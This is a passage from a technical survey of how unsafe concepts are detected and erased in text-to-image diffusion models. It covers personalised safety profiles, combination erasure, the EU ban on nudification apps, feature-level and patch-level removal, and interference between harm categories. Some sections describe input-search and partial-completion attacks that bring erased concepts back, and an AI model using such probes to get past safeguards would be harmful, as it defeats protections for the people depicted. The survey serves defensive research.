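PSA's standard is a profile that lists banned and allowed categories and includes details such as age, religion and health. Users have no numerical threshold to set. One language model condenses the profile into a sentence or two, and another turns that text into a vector of 4,096 numbers. New attention layers in the denoiser take this vector as input, and PSA adds their output to that of the layers that process the prompt.

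For training, the researchers made pairs of pictures, one from a harmful prompt and one from a safe rewrite of it. If the prompt is harmful and the user bans its category, the preferred picture is the safe one. If the user allows the category, it is the harmful one. For the rewritten prompt, the safe picture is always preferred. With ℓ as the error in predicting the noise added to a picture, the method calculates

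Δ = [ℓ_new(preferred) − ℓ_old(preferred)] − [ℓ_new(rejected) − ℓ_old(rejected)]

Training lowers Δ, which makes the new model better than the frozen original at denoising the preferred picture relative to the rejected one. Swapping the two pictures reverses the sign of Δ, so the same pair can push the model in opposite directions for two users.

Lei and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion XL with five simulated users and harmful prompts from their own dataset. Q16 and NudeNet judged the images.

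| Simulated user | What the user bans | Flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | – | 58.0% |
| Man, 35 | Only non-consensual content | 39.0% |
| Woman, 60 | Self-harm and sexual content | 32.9% |
| Man, 20 | Much the same, but tolerates some violence | 29.1% |
| Man, 19 | Hate, propaganda and violence | 15.8% |
| Girl, 5 | All seven categories | 9.6% |

The overall trend is as intended, but the settings don't fully control the result. The 20-year-old tolerates more than the 60-year-old, yet got slightly fewer flagged images. The 35-year-old bans almost nothing, yet the share of images that Qwen3-VL flagged for him fell from 84.2% to 33.0%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it flagged 29.5% for him, only slightly more than the 24.2% for the five-year-old. PSA seems to make images safer for everyone and then adjust them somewhat for the individual, perhaps because the safe picture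 is always the preferred one in training when the prompt is safe.

A stricter test requires an image to avoid everything the user bans and still show the requested content they allow. GPT-4.1-mini judged that 68.4% of PSA's images from Stable Diffusion XL passed, or 65.2% for users who weren't in the training data. The best alternative, in which a language model rewrote each prompt to suit the user before SafetyDPO generated the image, reached 57.2% and 54.4%, and the unmodified model reached 19.3% and 18.5%. The personal details seem to help here, since the pass rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 51.2% with the category lists alone and 64.3% with the personal details added.

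GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts matched the majority of three human experts in 84% of 120 cases. The same model had also inferred the users' preferences from their attributes and written the prompts. A high pass rate may therefore partly reflect agreement with the model's own inferences about what, say, a 60-year-old Christian woman with depression would find upsetting. Lei and colleagues recognise the risk of stereotyping and recommend that real systems ask users for their settings instead of inferring them, and that they have a minimum standard no user can switch off.

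The table compares what people have to supply to each judge.

| Judge | What people supply | Where the categories are | How to change the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Labelled body parts | The labels | Count different labels |
| Q16 | Photographs rated from morally bad to good | No explicit categories | Use new rated photographs |
| Qwen3-VL | A written instruction | Ten names in the instruction | Edit the text |
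| SafeDiffusion-R1's reward | Choices between pictures, plus eight phrases | The phrases and training prompts | Write new phrases and retrain |
| PSA | A profile for each user | The banned and allowed lists | Edit the profile, or retrain for a new category |

Q16 is the only one that doesn't depend on named categories, so it is a natural first filter for concepts without an established name, if reviewers can tolerate its false alarms.

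### When no single concept is unsafe

Discovered concepts can't always be judged safe or unsafe one at a time, because some are harmful only in certain contexts. A knife is harmless on a chopping board and threatening in an assault, and a feature for "knife" may respond equally to both. If 2% of pictures with knives showed an assault, suppressing the feature would remove the knife from 49 harmless pictures for every harmful one. "No weapons", one of SafeDiffusion-R1's safe phrases, is ambiguous in the same way.

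Harmless concepts can also become harmful together. Giving each concept a harm score and adding the scores up doesn't solve this. Suppose a judge flags a picture when the total exceeds a limit L. It should flag a child drinking wine and a gun in a school:

child + wine > L

school + gun > L

But it shouldn't flag a child in a school, or a still life with a wine bottle and an old hunting gun:

child + school ≤ L

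wine + gun ≤ L

The first two lines require the four scores to total more than 2L, and the last two require them to total no more than 2L, so no set of scores can satisfy all four. The judge therefore has to consider combinations, and 32,000 features form about 512 million pairs, before counting groups of three. Showing a vision-language model the whole picture is more practical than judging every pair. Developers could start with pairs that appear together unusually often, as Abdel Magid and colleagues did with Pick-a-Pic.

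Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, point out that there is no established list of harmful combinations. Their method, CoGFD, still starts from one that a person names, such as "kids drink wine". A language model proposes other combinations with the same theme, such as "boys drink beer", and breaks each into its parts, while a second one checks the proposed relations. The method then trains the denoiser to minimise

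a · exp(−D(combination)) + (1 − a) · exp(sum of D(part) over the parts)

Here a is a weight between 0 and 1, and D(p) measures how much the new model's noise predictions for prompt p differ from the original model's over the early denoising steps. The first term shrinks as the response to "kids drink wine" changes, and the second is smallest when the responses to "kids" and "wine" stay the same.

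When Nie and colleagues trained on the first quarter of the denoising process, the CLIP score fell from 33.1 to 22.4 for the erased combinations, but only from 31.4 to 29.8 for their parts. When they trained on the last quarter, the score for the combinations fell only to 31.0.

Another test involved erasing combinations of an object and a painting style. A classifier still recognised the object in 93.7% of pictures that combined it with other styles, compared with 98.8% before the erasure. With ESD, the figure was 47.5%, so ESD had removed much of the object along with the combination.

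To test CoGFD on harmful themes, the researchers assembled 100 combinations for each of ten themes. They gave CoGFD one combination per theme and generated five pictures from each of the other 99. On all ten themes, human reviewers found fewer inappropriate images with CoGFD than with any of five existing erasure methods. This is good evidence that a language model can extend one example to a theme, although a person still chose each theme.

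Some of those choices are debatable. The themes include underage drinking and weapons in schools, but also Muslims with pork and Muslims drinking alcohol. A picture of a Muslim man beside a pork counter could be an insult or could show him at work. Erasing these combinations blocks both kinds of picture and prevents the model from depicting Muslims who do drink.

### A harm that depends on consent

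Some harms depend on facts outside the picture, such as consent. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make certain intimate images, including apps that "undress" people in photographs. The ban covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A separate provision, which has no such consent test, bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

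Two identical pictures can therefore differ in legal status because one person agreed and the other didn't. A judge that sees only the picture must label both the same way. If 10% of such pictures were made with consent, blocking them all would be wrong in 10% of cases and allowing them all in 90%. A better classifier can't improve on this without other information. The prompt doesn't help much, because a user can claim to have permission without having it.

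Developers can avoid the question by blocking all realistic intimate images of identifiable people, though this also blocks some images that the law permits. The system must still recognise who is identifiable. A model may recognise a celebrity's face, but a private person's face is identifiable mainly to people who know them. A service could instead ask for proof of consent, which means checking people and documents rather than concepts.

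According to Jarovsky, the law's ban applies to a provider if the system is intended to make such material. It also applies if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of the system, without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The ban applies to users only when they use a system to make such material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

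The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine for breaking the ban as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so providers don't yet have final guidance on how the ban applies.

A discovered feature for nudity would be neither lawful nor unlawful under these rules. PSA's most permissive user bans only "non-consensual content", which raises a similar difficulty. A picture can show someone being forced to do something, but it can't show whether a real person agreed to appear in it.

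### Whether a written policy replaces the list

One view is that a written policy makes a concept list unnecessary. A rule against showing people being seriously injured would cover a guillotine even if nobody had thought of guillotines. The policy can include exceptions, and a vision-language model can apply it to the whole scene, which helps when harm depends on context, as with knives, or on a combination of concepts. Developers can also apply the policy after discovery, when they can recognise a harm from examples instead of having to imagine it beforehand.

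The evidence so far mostly supports the opposing view, that a policy only moves the naming elsewhere. Qwen3-VL's instruction names ten categories, SafeDiffusion-R1's phrases name several, and PSA's profiles consist largely of category names. A vaguer instruction, such as "flag anything harmful", would not remove the problem, because the model would rely on what it learned about harm in training, where its developers and data labellers had already made many of the decisions about what counts as harmful.

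Still, naming ten categories is much less work than naming every concept within them. Lei and colleagues' dataset contains 810 concepts in ten categories, or 81 for each category name the judge received. A policy can therefore replace most of the concept list, but someone still has to choose the broad standard, and it can omit a whole category. To measure how much a missing category matters, researchers could delete "propaganda" from the judge's instruction, add a general rule against deceiving or manipulating viewers, and count how many propaganda images the judge still flags.

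No wording of a rule would solve the problem of consent, because a picture doesn't show whether anyone consented. Even though the AI Act states its rule in detail, a judge that sees only the picture can't apply it.

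## Locating a concept inside the model and removing it there

After reviewers judge a discovered concept unsafe, developers still have to stop the model from depicting it. A natural approach is to find where the model represents the concept and intervene only there. The location can be the layers or units that respond to the concept, the part of the image it occupies, or the denoising steps at which it takes shape.

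### Layers and units

Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, looked for the best layer in text-to-video models. Their method, CLEAR, searches the layers of the text encoder, not those of the denoiser. For each concept, a language model writes pairs of prompts with and without it, such as a stunt performer with a parachute and the same performer without one. CLEAR trains a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's activations and also learns a preference for each layer, favouring layers that lower

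log(1 + shared / specific)

The "specific" and "shared" quantities are both weighted sums of the features' activations. "Specific" gives more weight to features that are inactive without the concept, and "shared" gives more weight to features that are active even without it. CLEAR then subtracts the concept's features at the layer it ranks highest.

For the video model Wan2.2, CLEAR chose layer 18 for nudity, layer 6 for parachutes and layer 2 for springer spaniels. It reduced the share of frames showing nudity from 67.3% to 11.1%. CLEAR did not always choose the best layer. When the researchers tried every fourth layer by hand, layer 12 removed the spaniel from all frames, while CLEAR's layer 2 left it in 4.8%. But CLEAR needs one training run, while trying every layer takes 24.

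The researchers also removed nudity at individual layers, one at a time. The table shows some of the results, including a score for how well the video matches the prompt.

| Layer | Frames with nudity | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 23.1 |
| 6 | 1.9% | 10.2 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 5.0 |
| 14 | 1.5% | 7.4 |
| 18 | 32.9% | 19.3 |
| 22 | 28.0% | 18.5 |

Subtraction at the earlier layers removed nearly all the nudity, but also much of what the user had asked for. Some of the difference between layers may come from the strength of the subtraction. In a separate test, apparently at layer 18, a slightly stronger subtraction reduced nudity from 11.1% to 3.2% and the match from 17.5 to 9.3, which is close to the result at layer 6. A fairer comparison would adjust the strength for each layer.

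In transformer-based image generators, the middle layers seem to be the best place to intervene. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three positions in FLUX.1: the text encoder; the middle blocks, where text and image information first mix; and the late blocks, which are closer to the finished picture. They trained autoencoders on the differences between activations for safe and harmful prompts in six harm categories, then adapted them to sexual content with a little new data.

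Steering in the middle blocks reduced the share of unsafe images across all seven categories from 24.7% to 18.9%. Steering in the text encoder reduced it to 20.5%, and steering in the late blocks to only 24.4%. The middle blocks had no such advantage before the adaptation, when steering there gave 24.3%, so the benefit depended on having examples from the new category. The full method, SafeDIG, also chooses the position and type of steering automatically, and it reduced the share to 11.5%. With SafeDIG, 38.0% of prompts still produced at least one unsafe image in ten attempts, compared with 54.0% originally.

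*What Concepts Lie Within?* narrows a concept's location to attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within each layer. FLUX.1 has 1,368 of them. The researchers measured how strongly each head connects a word to the image, using prompts that covered 100 kinds of object. The most sensitive 5% of heads, about 68, accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity. In one example, blocking the word "nude" in only the most sensitive 5% removed the nudity, while blocking it in the least sensitive 99% did not.

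A word's sensitivities across all the heads form a signature. The method compares the signature of each word in the prompt with those of known risky and safe concepts, and weakens the influence of words whose signatures are closer to the risky ones. This can catch words such as "body" and "skin", which are harmless in most prompts. But 45.9% of the original nudity detections remained, as did 52.3% of the horror images and 22.7% of those showing drug use. The risky signatures come from prompts about named concepts, so this method also needs a list of unsafe concepts.

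He, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Neuron Works*, use a still smaller unit. Their "neuron" is one feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To find it, they start with a list of words for the concept and have a language model write 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". They keep features that are active only for the prompts with the concept, rank them by how often and how strongly they activate, and subtract the top one:

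h_new = h − λ · z · d

Here h is the text embedding, d is the feature's direction, z is its activation for the concept and λ sets the strength. As written, the formula subtracts the same amount whether or not the user's prompt activates the feature.

Removing this one feature reduced NudeNet's detections on the I2P prompts from 646 to 25, and removing 20 features reduced them to 17. For violence, the share of images that Q16 flagged fell from 40.1% to 17.7%, but ESD did slightly better at 16.7%. One feature may be too narrow for a category as varied as violence. The test may be somewhat favourable to this method, because the autoencoder's training texts included the I2P prompts.

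### The part of the picture

The denoiser has a separate activation vector for each small patch of the picture, so a sparse autoencoder can show which patches contain a concept. Cassano and colleagues tested whether locating a concept this way makes it easier to remove, using four autoencoders, including those from SAeUron and the label-trained SAEmnesia.

They mark a patch if at least one of the concept's features is more active there than its average over a validation set:

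M = 1 if zₙ > μₙ for any feature n chosen for the concept, otherwise 0

zₙ is the feature's activation in the patch, and μₙ is its average at the same denoising step. The marked patches are scattered at first, then concentrate on the object as the image becomes clearer.

SAeUron and SAEmnesia remove the concept by steering. Where a chosen feature is above its average, they replace its activation z with

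z′ = γ · m · z

where m is the feature's average activation in examples of the concept, and γ is a negative multiplier between −1 and −30. If z is 2, m is 1.5 and γ is −10, the new value is −30. The decoder then rebuilds the patch's activation from the altered features.

In an example with horses, weak multipliers left the horse in the picture and strong ones spoiled the image. The autoencoder's features are never negative during training, so its decoder was never trained on a value like −30. With SAeUron's median multiplier, 27.6% of the resulting values fell outside the distribution of ordinary activations. The vectors' lengths, normally around 100, reached 1,000. The denoiser wasn't trained on such activations either, and it often produced grey blobs, blank areas or ghostly outlines.

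Cassano and colleagues therefore use the autoencoder only to find the concept. They replace each marked patch's activation with that of an unmarked patch, chosen at random from the same picture at the same denoising step. To remove a horse standing in a field, for example, they replace the horse's activations with ones from the grass and sky. The denoiser has just produced these replacements itself, so they are much closer to what its later layers normally receive.

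The table compares the two approaches on pictures of 20 kinds of object. Erasure success is the share of images in which a classifier no longer recognises the requested object. A vision-language model checked the images for visible artefacts. Without erasure, it found them in 2% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% from SDXL-Turbo.

| Autoencoder | Erasure success, steering | Erasure success, replacement | Artefacts, steering | Artefacts, replacement |
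|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.4% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE (also trained with labels) | 78.1% | 94.0% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| Autoencoder for SDXL-Turbo | 13.9% | 14.4% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

Replacement caused far fewer artefacts with every autoencoder, usually with similar erasure success. The comparison probably understates replacement's advantage, because a grey blob where the horse should be counts as a successful erasure. The automatic judge also missed many artefacts. On a smaller set of images, a majority of 18 people found artefacts in 90.7% of those steered with SAEmnesia, while the judge found them in only 39.5%. For images made with replacement, the majority found artefacts in 10.0% and the judge in 14.0%.

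On SDXL-Turbo, replacement removed most of the artefacts, but the classifier still recognised the object in about 86% of images, so a clean picture doesn't mean the concept is gone.

The mask also has to extend slightly beyond the object. With SAeUron's autoencoder, replacing only the marked patches gave 49.1% erasure success, and adding a one-patch margin raised it to 85.4%. Information about an object spreads into neighbouring patches, so the denoiser can apparently restore the object from what is left around it. This may also be why, in a test with SAEmnesia, random replacements worked better than the nearest unmarked patch (77.8% success against 59.5%).

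A wider margin changes more of the picture. If diagonal neighbours count, a marked block of 4 by 4 patches grows to 6 by 6, so the method replaces 36 patches instead of 16. With SAeUron, the margin reduced a classifier's accuracy at recognising the requested painting style from 98.0% to 86.6%, still above the 74.1% with steering. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes how suppressing a concept only in its own region can still weaken concepts close to it in meaning.

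The benefit of replacement varied widely between objects. With SAeUron, it cut the artefact rate from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and the rate stayed at 31.4% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the autoencoder detects each concept. The result for humans is a concern because many harmful images depict something happening to a person.

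For nudity, steering with SAEmnesia reduced NudeNet's detections on the I2P prompts from 743 to 47, but 98% of the altered images had artefacts, so some of the apparent improvement in safety may have come from damaging the images. Replacement reduced the detections further, to 27, and the artefact rate to 39.7%, which is still high.

Replacement also needs part of the picture to be free of the concept. If the mask covers everything, the method uses random noise instead. It is therefore poorly suited to removing an artistic style or a scene that is harmful as a whole.

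Finding a concept therefore doesn't by itself provide a way to remove it. A feature can reliably indicate a horse even if changing its value has unpredictable effects on the rest of the picture. Precise location also isn't clearly necessary for good results. SalUn, which adjusts the weights most relevant to the concept, averaged 94.3% across erasure success and two measures of how well it preserved other content. Replacement averaged between 84.4% and 95.3% with the three autoencoders for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

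### The denoising step

A method can also wait until the concept starts to appear. Like the safe denoiser, such a method works from an estimate of the finished picture, which comes from removing all of the predicted noise at once:

estimated picture = (z − √(1 − a) · ε) / √a

Here z is the noisy latent, ε is the predicted noise, and a is the picture's share of the latent's variance at that step, with noise making up the rest. The estimate is blurry in the early steps but often clear enough to show a body or a bird.

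*Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to check this estimate for the target concept after 10 and 30 of 50 steps. If the concept is present, the method replaces the prompt's influence in the remaining steps with that of a harmless text, which for nudity is "Covered from neck to toe in clothing". Otherwise, generation continues unchanged.

After the early check, the method applies the replacement only where the image features match the concept's name. Applying it to the whole picture removed about as much nudity but reduced the CLIP score of the corrected images from 26.5 to 20.9. After the late check, the method changes the whole picture because few steps remain to correct it.

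The timing of the check involves a trade-off, because detection becomes more accurate as the picture forms but correction becomes harder. A single check left nudity in 12.0% of images when it came after 10 steps, 22.0% after 20, 40.0% after 30 and 53.5% after 40. A check before the first step left nudity in 58.0% of images, only slightly below the unmodified model's 61.5%, because there was almost nothing to detect. CoGFD also worked much better on the early steps.

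With both checks, nudity fell to 4.0% and birds from 89.5% to 3.5%. NudeNet and an object detector scored these results, so the drops don't depend only on the judgement of the model that guided the method. Shocking images fell only from 95.0% to 37.0%, even though the researchers added terms such as "blood" and "unusual faces" to the check. A broad category is harder both to recognise in a blurry estimate and to replace with a single harmless text.

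Checking the picture instead of the prompt can catch nudity that the user never requested. It also leaves harmless pictures alone, apart from false alarms. But Concept Corrector still needs a name for the concept and a description of what to show instead.

### Whether the concept is gone or only avoided

*TRACE* (2025) describes complete erasure as leaving no distinguishable representation of the concept anywhere in the generation process. Methods that act only during generation can't meet this standard because they leave the model's weights unchanged, so an attacker who can optimise the prompt may get around them. In one test of this kind of attack, the erasure success of patch replacement with SAeUron's autoencoder fell from 84.6% to 28.3%.

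Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. Lu and colleagues distinguish avoidance, in which the usual words no longer lead to the concept but the model can still depict it, from destruction, in which the model can no longer depict it at all. They applied seven erasure methods to ten objects and three artistic styles, then tried to bring the concepts back. Their probes included searching for inputs that would still produce the concept, giving the model part of a picture to complete, and adding randomness during generation.

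The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, both with ordinary prompts and after the more effective of two input searches, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts when a prompt asked for them. RECE repeats UCE's edit on embeddings that still produce the concept. STEREO also searches for such inputs, but then retrains the model. Gradient ascent trains the model to be worse at denoising pictures of the concept. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to depict the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

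| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, after input search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |

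All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts. After the search, the concept returned in most images from UCE, RECE and the cross-attention version of ESD, which suggests that these methods mainly teach the model to avoid the concept. Similarly, Yang et al., in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, found that attacks reactivated concept-related states inside the model that erasure had switched off.

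The three most resistant methods did the most damage to unrelated concepts. After gradient ascent, the search recovered the target in 6.5% of images, but the model produced a recognisable version of an unrelated concept only about half the time. Developers seem to have to choose between leaving the concept recoverable and damaging other content, at least with these methods.

The results also depend on the test, so a method that passes one test may still leave the concept recoverable in another way. Lu and colleagues had the original model start a picture and STEREO's model finish it. The erased concept was recognisable in 3.2% of cases when the original model had completed 5 of the 50 steps, and in 21.2% when it had completed 10. For UCE, the figures were 42.7% and 62.1%.

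A successful probe doesn't prove that the model kept the concept, however. A thorough search might produce a church by combining walls, windows and a spire, which the model should still be able to depict. A half-finished picture already contains some information about the missing object. Running the same probes on a model that had never seen a church would show how much of the recovery comes from the probe itself. Lu and colleagues also cover no harm category and explicitly leave out abstract ideas such as violence.

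How much the distinction matters depends on who controls the model. Avoidance may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and can limit what users submit. It is much weaker protection for an openly released model, since anyone can retrain it or search for inputs that still produce the concept.

### Removing a concept that has no name

Many of these methods use a concept's name mainly to find where the concept is located in the model. Developers may be able to skip that step if a discovery method has already produced a numbered feature with example pictures.

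| Method | What it normally needs | Use on an unnamed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Patch replacement with an unlabelled autoencoder | The numbers of the concept's features | Yes |
| Steering with SAeUron | Feature numbers and a suitable multiplier | Yes, but someone has to tune the multiplier |
| SAEmnesia and G-SAE | Concept labels during training | Not without labelling examples and retraining |
| He and colleagues' single feature | A word list and prompt pairs | Yes, if the feature is in the text encoder |
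| CLEAR and SafeDIG | Prompt pairs | Only if someone can write suitable pairs |
| Attention-head signatures | Prompts with a word for the concept | Only if particular words trigger it |
| Concept Corrector | A name and a harmless replacement text | Partly, with the feature as the detector |
| ESD and UCE | A text embedding of the concept | Perhaps, with an embedding recovered from pictures |

Patch replacement looks like the best fit for removing an unnamed concept. Its mask needs only the feature's index and average activation, and the method doesn't need a multiplier or a description of what to show instead. It can also remove content that the prompt doesn't mention, which a feature in the text encoder may not represent. But Cassano and colleagues tested it only on concepts that already had names, so using it on an unnamed one is still a proposal.

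The main difficulty may be finding all the relevant features. With SAEmnesia, replacing patches marked by one nudity feature left 27 detections, and using two left 7. For a named concept, researchers can rank every feature against labelled examples and add features until the concept disappears. A reviewer who has found one feature for an unnamed concept doesn't know how many others there are. The pictures that most activate that feature could serve as labelled examples for finding the rest, but they would tend to miss forms of the concept that it doesn't detect.

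The same pictures might also make a permanent change possible. Dark Miner erases what a pool of images shows. Developers normally choose the pool by naming a concept, but a discovered feature could supply the pictures instead. Nobody seems to have tried this. The pictures would need to have little in common apart from the unsafe concept, or the method could also erase their shared background.

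## Conflicts between harm categories during generation

Most image generation services have to suppress several kinds of harm at once, usually by giving a safety method one long list of terms. Xiang and colleagues found that a longer list can reduce protection, because the directions that lead away from different harm categories can interfere when a method applies them together. They call this interference a harmful conflict. It can arise in the denoiser's noise predictions, where SLD intervenes, and in the text embeddings, where SAFREE does.

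A harmful conflict can take two forms. In misdirection, a method steers away from one category while the image is moving towards another, which may leave the harm in place or make it worse. In dilution, a method combines several categories, and the combined steering is too weak against the relevant one.

### How two directions can interfere

Suppose the direction towards sexual content is the unit vector a = (1, 0) and the direction towards hate is b = (−1/2, √3/2), which is 120 degrees away. Their average is (1/4, √3/4). Its component along a is 1/4, and so is its component along b. A method that subtracted this average would push away from each category with only a quarter of the strength it would have if it subtracted that category's vector alone. For two unit vectors at any angle θ, the remaining fraction is

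(1 + cos θ) / 2

This is one half when the vectors are perpendicular and zero when they are opposite. If seven categories were all perpendicular to one another, each would keep one seventh of its strength.

The same two vectors can illustrate misdirection. Subtracting b alone changes the component along a by −cos 120°, or +1/2, so moving the picture away from hate would also move it half as far towards sexual content. This happens only when the angle between the vectors is greater than 90 degrees.

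The example shows how a conflict could arise, but SLD doesn't average vectors. Schramowski and colleagues put all 20 default terms into one prompt, and the denoiser makes a single noise prediction for the whole prompt.

To measure dilution inside the model, Xiang and colleagues compared the direction g for the whole list with the direction gₖ for category k. Their "retention ratio" works out to be

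(g · gₖ) / (‖g‖ · ‖gₖ‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two. For prompts about sex, the sexual category had a notably low ratio, and the values varied from one denoising step to the next. A cosine measures only direction, so it can miss part of the loss. In the example above it would be 1/2, although only 1/4 of the strength remains.

The researchers also used principal component analysis to plot the category directions in three dimensions, and some pointed in opposite directions. These plots are weaker evidence because the standard version first subtracts the average, which can make similar directions look opposed. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) are only 37 degrees apart, but subtracting their average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposite.

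### Steering away from the wrong category

Generated images provide better evidence. In their experiment with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, described earlier, Xiang and colleagues also used SLD to steer generation away from categories that didn't match the prompts. NudeNet classified the images from the sexual prompts, and Q16 classified those from the violent prompts. The table shows the rates of harmful images with SLD's default terms.

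| Categories SLD steers away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (no safeguard) | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering away from sexual content alone nearly eliminated nudity, while steering away from all seven categories left it in almost half of the images. This is strong evidence that adding categories dilutes the safeguard. Steering away from hate left more nudity than using no safeguard, which is much weaker evidence that suppressing one harm can amplify another.

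The researchers repeated the experiment with the two other lists described earlier, with SAFREE, and with Stable Diffusion 3. The next table gives the results for the sexual prompts.

| Setting | No safeguard | Sexual content only | All categories | Hate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, default terms | 67.2% | 3.2% | 48.8% | 72.4% |
| SLD, category names | 67.2% | 12.2% | 42.9% | 72.7% |
| SLD, longer list written by a GPT model | 67.2% | 2.8% | 25.8% | 67.4% |
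| SAFREE | 67.2% | 32.6% | 63.0% | 72.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0% | 7.8% | 18.2% | 50.2% |

Dilution appears in every row. It is smallest on Stable Diffusion 3, but even there the gap of 10.4 percentage points is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Sometimes a single extra category is enough to cause dilution. With the longer list, adding the hate terms to the sexual terms raised the harmful rate from 2.8% to 28.2%, slightly more than adding all the other categories did.

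The problem was much milder for violent prompts, where using all the categories instead of only "violence" raised the harmful rate by 1.2 to 7.8 points across the same five settings. The experiments cover only these two kinds of prompt, so dilution could be larger or smaller for self-harm or hate.

The main evidence for amplification is the rise from 67.2% to 72.4%. If the two sets of images are independent samples, this 5.2-point difference is about 1.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Both sets came from the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt might give a clearer answer.

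The repeats are inconclusive. The rise of 5.5 points with category names is probably not separate evidence, because the default terms for hate seem to be the same single word, "hate". With SAFREE, the rate rose by a similar 5.4 points, which adds some support, although the prompts and model were the same. With the longer list, which adds words such as "racism" and "slur", the rate rose by only 0.2 points. On Stable Diffusion 3, it fell by 0.8 points.

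On the violent prompts, steering away from the wrong category reduced the harmful rate by at least 11.8 points in all 15 tests. Perhaps steering away from hate or crime also removes weapons and blood. Q16 also responds to a wider range of content than NudeNet, so any change that makes a picture blander could lower the Q16 score.

Dilution is better established than the amplification that Yousaf and colleagues want future methods to account for, and in these experiments it was up to nine times as large. Amplification may still happen occasionally.

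### Why a joined list can be weaker

SLD makes one prediction for the whole list, so averaging can't explain its dilution. The terms may instead compete inside the denoiser. At each position in the image, the cross-attention weights add up to 1, so an extra word can reduce the influence of the others. Only a few of the 20 default terms concern sex, so a prompt with all 20 may produce a direction towards a vaguely unpleasant scene that has little to do with nudity.

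Cancellation doesn't explain SAFREE's results either. If each term is a column of the matrix C, adding terms enlarges the unsafe space, so the projection removes at least as much from a given word as before. Yet the harmful rate nearly doubled when SAFREE received all the categories. The cause may be how SAFREE selects the words to project. It picks those that stand out from the rest of the prompt, and fewer may stand out when the unsafe space is large.

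Joined lists can still work well. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 text-to-image models on the I2P prompts and compared two ways of applying one general list for all the categories. Negative prompting replaces the unprompted noise prediction in classifier-free guidance with a prediction for the unwanted text. Semantic guidance adds a separate term that pushes away from that text and changes only the most relevant values in the latent.

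| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Sexual prompts | All I2P prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 29% | 38% |
| Negative prompting | 8% | 16% |
| Semantic guidance | 5% | 11% |

Both methods reduced harm in all 11 models. The difference from Xiang and colleagues' results may come from the prompts. I2P's prompts come from ordinary users and often don't ask for anything harmful, so a weak intervention may be enough. The 500 sexual prompts came from a safety benchmark and produced nudity more than twice as often. Brack and colleagues also counted only exposed genitalia, while Xiang and colleagues counted any exposed body part that NudeNet detected with a score above 0.5.

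Another option is to keep the list but give each concept its own term. *SEGA* (2023), which introduced semantic guidance, calculates a separate direction for each concept i and adds them up:

total push = Σᵢ μᵢ · [ε(z, uᵢ) − ε(z)]

Here uᵢ is the text for one concept, and μᵢ is zero except at the largest 1% to 5% of the values in that concept's direction. Adding directions weakens them less than averaging does. The two vectors in the earlier example would keep half their strength instead of a quarter, and perpendicular vectors would keep all of it.

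Using so few values also makes overlap between concepts less likely. If each of seven concepts used a random 5% of the values, about 26% of one concept's values would also belong to at least one other concept. If each used 1%, about 6% would. Related harms probably overlap more than this, because they tend to affect the same parts of the picture.

In a test on faces, people judged that four simultaneous edits (glasses, a smile, curls and a beard) had all succeeded in 90.7% of images. Another set of four succeeded in 75.6%, so the edits may interfere with each other somewhat. *SEGA* also reports large reductions in harmful output on harmful prompts, but it compares the method only with no safeguard, so it is unclear whether separate terms work better than a joined list. Xiang and colleagues left this approach out of their main comparison.

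### Choosing one category at each step

Xiang and colleagues propose to avoid combining categories at all. Their method, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), works with an existing safeguard and requires no training. With SLD, it does the following at every denoising step:

1. For each category i, it runs the denoiser on that category's terms hᵢ and subtracts the unprompted prediction, which gives gᵢ = ε(z, hᵢ) − ε(z).
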